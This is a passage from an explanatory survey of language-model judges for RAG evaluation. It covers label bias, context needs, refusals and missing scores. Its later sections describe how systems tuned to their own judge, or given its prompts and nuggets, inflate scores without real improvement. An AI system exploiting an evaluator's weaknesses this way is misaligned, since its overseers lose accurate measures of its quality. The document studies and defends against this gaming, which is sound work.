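Developers often read a judge's explanation to check whether its verdict makes sense, but this helps only if the explanation gives the actual reasons for the verdict. To test this, Tapwal and colleagues showed judges two paraphrases with the same content, and labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. They then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges. Because the texts stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdict or explanation came from the labels.

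The explanation sometimes shifted to match the label even when the verdict stayed the same. This happened in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in at most 10% of the other three judges'. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a change that large would mean the two explanations had almost opposite meanings, so the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed.

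Their remedy has the judge quote evidence for each criterion before giving any score, then score from those notes alone and derive its verdict from the scores. With this method, padding shifted at most 2% of verdicts. When the researchers first gave false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 75% to 85% under the other two prompts.

Part of the improvement may come from the judge calling more pairs a tie. Under the new method, it called 82% to 94% of pairs ties when it saw no labels. Ties were correct here because the paraphrases had the same content, but the test doesn't show whether the judge could still detect a real difference. The study also covers only small models and gives no confidence intervals.

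### What the judge has to see

A judge can't find a contradiction with a passage it hasn't been given. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much this matters by giving the same judges different inputs. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the RAG system replied that the retrieved passages didn't include this information. When the judge was given only this answer, it found no fault in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

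Kumar and colleagues asked three judges whether 1,100 claims had support, with and without the source document. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, little better than guessing, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Having the source made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

#### The question and the reference answer

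Showing the judge the question sometimes made it less accurate. On one set of short answers, a judge that saw only the answer wrongly rejected 20% of the correct ones. When it also saw the question, it rejected 54%, perhaps because it compared the answer with what it had learned in training. The prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not explain the whole increase. In another test, adding the question to the source neither helped the judge detect errors nor reduced false alarms. A judge still needs the question to decide whether an answer is complete.

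Adding a reference answer made the judge less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 76.9% with only the article, but adding a correct reference summary lowered it to 61.8%. The judge apparently rejected true sentences because the reference didn't mention them. In the insurance example, such a judge might reject "frost damage is excluded" because the short reference answer covers only water damage. On questions with a single correct answer, adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by about five points.

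#### Wrong passages and long contexts

If a bug in the evaluation software attaches the wrong passages, the judge may do worse than with no passages. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash answers that had no errors and counted the errors it reported. It reported 20.9 per answer when given the source of a different answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. These counts are high partly because they combine three runs.

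Adding two to ten irrelevant documents alongside the right source did much less damage, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. Long sources were a bigger problem. On summaries of long documents, showing the judge the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

One possible remedy is to show the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim. For question answering, these sentences made up 11% of the source. With them, the judge found 90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% with the full text, and made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer. The judge became less accurate when it had to restate the long document first.

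The share of errors found in these RAG tests depends on how Kumar and colleagues matched complaints to errors. A small language model decided whether a complaint identified an error that people had marked for the main results. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, seeing the source made no significant difference to the share found. The test with 1,100 claims doesn't have this problem, because its labels apply directly to the judge's verdicts.

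### True statements that the context doesn't contain

Evaluators differ on how to treat statements like the earlier remark about burst pipes. According to DataRobot's documentation for its faithfulness test, the judge should count a true statement as a hallucination if the context doesn't contain it.

In *Play Favorites*, the human raters and the judges had different instructions on this point. The raters judged how much of the answer's information was in the input or passages, or could easily be inferred from them, while the judges had the looser prompt described earlier. The remark about burst pipes could therefore lower the human rating but not the judge's, even if both followed their instructions.

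The formula that converts a judge's verdicts into a score can also change the result. The judge in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) labels each claim supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, where "ambiguous" includes partly supported claims. The faithfulness score counts ambiguous claims as faithful. If six of ten claims are supported, three are ambiguous and one is unsupported, faithfulness is 0.9. A formula that counted only supported claims would give 0.6 for the same verdicts.

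### Refusals

"I could not find this in the documents" is a good answer only if the documents don't contain the information. A recall score normally gives it 0 either way, because it contains none of the expected facts. The completeness prompt in *Play Favorites* lets the judge rate a refusal as complete if refusing was appropriate.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) treats refusals as a separate category instead of placing them on the same scale as other answers. Its judge, Qwen3-30B, labels each response as a refusal, a correct answer or a wrong answer. A developer can then count how often the system refused when the context was sufficient and how often it answered when the context was insufficient.

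### Answers that get no score

A judge's software can also fail to produce a score. *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often, across five datasets, the Ragas faithfulness score returned an error instead of a number.

| Dataset | Default version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company reports) | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 58.9% | 0.1% |
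| CovidQA | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| RAGTruth | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| PubMedQA | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Ragas first splits an answer into statements, but answers in FinanceBench are often a single number, such as "$2850.00". Many had no full stop, so the code that looks for sentences found none. Goh and colleagues added the missing full stops and replaced the default models with gpt-4o-mini. They report that adding full stops reduced these failures, although their table shows only the combined effect of both changes.

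The modified version was hardly better at finding wrong answers in FinanceBench, even though it scored all of them. A direct rating from 1 to 5 by gpt-4o-mini did better. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) also found that this kind of rating was one of the two best methods on FinanceBench. In both studies, the other leading method was a product of Cleanlab, the company that published the first study and hosts the code for the second. The failure counts don't depend on how well that product works.

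Missing scores can distort a comparison between systems. If the software drops answers without a score, the FinanceBench average covers only the remaining 16.5%, which probably contain more full sentences than the rest. If it counts missing scores as 0, "24 months" could get 0 while "The cover lasts 24 months." gets 1.

Some software fills in a missing verdict without recording that it did so. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it entered a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points during the debates, but the program hadn't logged when it failed to read a verdict, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the discussion. Evaluators should report how many verdicts were missing and what the software did with them.

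### What better judges fix, and how BLEU differs

More accurate judges are generally less sensitive to order. Across Yang and colleagues' eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar and the share of choices that changed with order correlated at −0.96. But *Judging Against the Reference* found that larger judges still failed when a reference answer conflicted with what they had learned in training. A better model also can't recover a passage that the evaluator didn't show it.

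BLEU has none of this variation, so rerunning it can't reveal its error. It gives answer A, which is wrong, a higher score than answer B every time.

As in the retail study, a fixed error may barely affect a ranking if it affects all systems about equally. In the trivia study, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues also used a simple check that accepts any answer containing a reference answer. It agreed with people on individual answers much less than GPT-4 Turbo did (0.64 against 0.87 on Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa). Yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a ρ of 0.99, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. However, these were short factual answers, and the error is unequal when only some systems use the same wording as the references.

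## What happens when a system is tuned to its own judge?

Developers can also build a language-model judge into the RAG system, for example to discard draft answers that the context doesn't support. If they then grade the finished system with the same judge or a similar one, the evaluation becomes circular. The system has already removed the errors this judge can detect, so it will miss most of the errors that remain when used for grading.

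Suppose the context supports 70% of a system's answers, and the judge accepts 90% of the supported answers and 40% of the unsupported ones. The system's score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If the developer makes the system redraft each answer until the judge accepts it, and the judge always repeats its verdicts, the score rises to 100%, but only 0.63/0.75 = 84% of the answers are supported. The share of supported answers has risen by 14 points, not the 25 points that the score suggests. A rival system with 90% supported answers and no built-in judge would score 85% and rank lower, even though more of its answers are supported.

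Correcting for the judge's known error rates doesn't help. The judge now accepts every unsupported answer that reaches a customer, so its specificity has fallen from 60% to 0%. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would put the share of supported answers at (1 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.6 + 0.9 − 1), an impossible 120%.

### The dispute over UMBRELA

The main dispute about circularity concerns grades for retrieved passages, not for answers. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version of a relevance grader that Microsoft had developed for Bing. A language model reads a query and a passage and grades how relevant the passage is. In the automatic nugget procedure at TREC 2024, these grades determined which passages supplied the nuggets.

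TREC's organisers also used UMBRELA to score that year's retrieval systems. Its ranking of the systems agreed closely with the ranking from human grades (τ = 0.89), and having people help with the grading did not raise the correlation. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's grades "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagree. They point out that weak submissions, which any grader can spot, inflate the correlation. Among the 20 best submissions, τ was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers depend on these comparisons to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. But τ also falls because the best submissions are similar, and people had graded only 27 queries. A second group of human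 assessors might have disagreed with the first nearly as often, and Clarke and Dietz have no figure for that.

Their deeper objection is that grading passages and ranking them are the same task. Anyone can sort passages by a model's relevance grades, so close agreement with people may only show that UMBRELA is a good retrieval method. To demonstrate the risk, Clarke's team entered a submission that used a language model's grades to exploit the automatic scoring. It came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. The team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping the official prompt secret might not have prevented this.

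Such grades can also bring real improvements. Another of the team's submissions used them to re-sort the organisers' baseline results, which rose from 9th to 4th place under human grading and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They re-sorted the passages in every submission by UMBRELA's grades and compared the automatic and human rankings again.

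| Submissions compared | τ, as submitted | τ, after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Re-sorting consistently raised the submissions' human scores, but it raised their automatic scores far more. Twelve submissions scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human graders. Among the best five, τ was −0.40, so the human and automatic rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs.

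This is an extreme case, because every submission used the exact grades that were later used to score it. Re-sorting also made the submissions more alike, which by itself lowers τ but can't explain the near-perfect scores.

Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that when a model supplies the correct answers for a test, it also sets a ceiling on measured performance. If a retriever finds a relevant passage that the model wrongly rejects, the retriever loses points for a correct result. Human assessors' mistakes also set a ceiling, but a system can't consult the assessors while it runs.

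### Why both sides can be right

The organisers found that UMBRELA ranked submissions from 2024 much as people did, but few of those submissions had a language-model grader built in. Clarke and Dietz simulated systems that all contain the grader, and the organisers' correlation is little evidence of how well UMBRELA would rank those.

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how a high correlation can persuade developers to trust a judge. They then build the judge into their systems because it improves them, and the correlation no longer applies to the systems in use. Dietz also expects judges to become worse at separating the best systems as more of them satisfy everything the judge checks.

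TREC's nugget scores have not shown such a decline so far. Their system-level τ with human scores, measured on about 20 questions each year, was almost the same in 2025 as Pradeep and colleagues found in 2024. The judges and the number of submissions changed between the two years, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. Upadhyay and colleagues also kept human assessors for the 2025 campaign.

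### A system with access to its own evaluation

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a RAG system's scores rise when it has access to parts of its evaluation. They built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, and tested it on 19 requests from NeuCLIR, a TREC 2024 track with news documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had written all the nuggets without help from a language model. Crucible and the judge, AutoARGUE, both used Llama 3.3 70B. AutoARGUE used it to check which nuggets each sentence covered and whether the citations supported the sentence.

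The percentages in the table are relative to the basic version of Crucible, so a rise of 50% could mean a change from 0.4 to 0.6.

| What Crucible had access to | Effect on the judge's scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose 18–20% |
| The judge's prompt for finding nuggets | Share of relevant sentences rose 3–7%, but nugget recall mostly fell |
| The assessors' nuggets | Nugget recall rose 44–59% |
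| The nuggets and the prompts | 0.97–0.99 on all measures, including nugget recall and citation support |

Nugget recall mostly fell in the second row because Crucible used the prompt only to remove sentences. The prompts alone had a moderate effect, while access to the nuggets had a large one. Having people write the nuggets did not protect the evaluation once the system had access to them.

The near-perfect scores in the last row are an upper limit, since a developer will rarely have the complete list of nuggets. But a system's own nuggets can partly overlap with that list by accident. Without access to the list, Crucible generated a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, which was also one of the assessors' nuggets. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a language model drafts the official list, as at TREC 2024.

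#### Did the reports get better?

The evidence from human readers is too thin to settle the question, because the researchers who built the system compared reports on only one topic, the lawsuits against Bayer. One report came from basic Crucible and the other from the version with the nuggets and prompts. The researchers couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the second report's citations more faithful, and the team recommends the citation filter for future systems.

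At TREC 2025, AutoARGUE checked citations in the RAGTIME track, while people checked them in the RAG track. In RAGTIME, filtering raised Crucible's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, the team's submissions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the filter exploits a weakness in the judge.

That is plausible, but the two tracks had different requests and documents, which may explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would have people check the citations in the same reports that AutoARGUE scored, with and without the filter.

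### Tuning a system to BLEU

Developers can also raise BLEU without improving the answers. Answer A in the insurance example, which wrongly gives the cover as ten years, would still have a high BLEU score with any other wrong number. A system trained to maximise BLEU could learn the references' usual phrasing and gain most of the points without finding the right period. The fine-tuned T5-large in the graph-to-text study by Priyanka and colleagues may be a real example, since it led on BLEU but not on faithfulness.

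A faithfulness judge is easier to exploit than BLEU on a new question, because a running system can score every reply with the judge before sending it but has no reference answer for computing BLEU. This also makes the judge more useful as a component, since the system can use it to remove some unsupported claims.

### Judges and nuggets from a different model

An obvious safeguard is to grade with a model that the system doesn't use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *DoGMaTiQ*. Their tool writes nuggets as question-and-answer pairs. They used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with Llama to rank 59 submissions to RAGTIME 2025, ten of which used Crucible with Llama. The table compares these rankings with two others based on human-written nuggets. In one, AutoARGUE matched the nuggets to the reports, and in the other, people did.

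| Who wrote the nuggets | τ with human nuggets, matched by AutoARGUE | τ with human nuggets, matched by people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |
| People, with AutoARGUE matching | – | 0.578 |

The middle column suggests strong circularity. Submissions that used Crucible scored much higher relative to the others with Llama's nuggets than with human nuggets. But in the last column, Claude's advantage disappears. It returns only in a weighted version of τ that emphasises the top of the ranking (0.383 against 0.287).

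Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to the person making the request, so they may simply have been worse. Li and colleagues expect Claude's nuggets to inflate the scores of a Crucible system built on Claude, but they didn't test this.

Using a different model as the judge may help, but it has limits. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that models from different companies still share training data, and that developers can tune a system to a panel of judges as well as to a single one. The nine judges described earlier made overlapping errors, which supports the point about shared training data.

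Organisers can also keep parts of the evaluation secret. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests judges on current RAG systems' answers and withholds the human judgments until the evaluation cycle ends, so a judge can't have learned them in training. TREC's *Call for Participation* lists Auto-Judge as a new track for 2026. This secrecy protects the test of the judge, but developers can still build the same judge into their systems afterwards.

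### Nuggets that start with a person

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people decide what an answer should contain and that a language model only helps with wording and matching. In the prototype, an expert reads anonymous answers from several systems, highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each point as one an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model turns each point into a question, which the expert can edit. It then shows which answers match, so the expert can reword a question that is too broad or too narrow.

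Dietz argues against having people correct nuggets that a model has drafted, as happened at TREC 2024, because people tend to accept a model's suggestions. Pradeep and colleagues take the time their assessors spent on each question as a sign of careful editing, but careful editors may still overlook a fact that the draft omits.

Dietz reports no test of the prototype, so it isn't known whether its nuggets are better, or whether they are harder for a system to predict. Experts work from the systems' answers, so they can also miss facts that every system leaves out. If no system mentions the frost exclusion, an expert may not think to add it, and every system will look more complete than it is.

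### Fresh human ratings

Dietz's main recommendation in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* is to compare the judge with new human ratings of current systems in every evaluation cycle. The ratings have to be new because developers can train on old ones once they are public. No study described here tests how often this comparison is necessary, but in a simulation, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63 when the systems changed.

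A single company can manage the cost of having people check answers. In the example at the start of this section, the judge's score rose from 75% to 100% while the true share of supported answers rose from 70% to 84%. If people checked 200 random answers from each version, they would measure a gain of about 14 points, with a margin of error of 8. That would be enough to show that the system had improved and that the judge's 25-point gain overstated the improvement.
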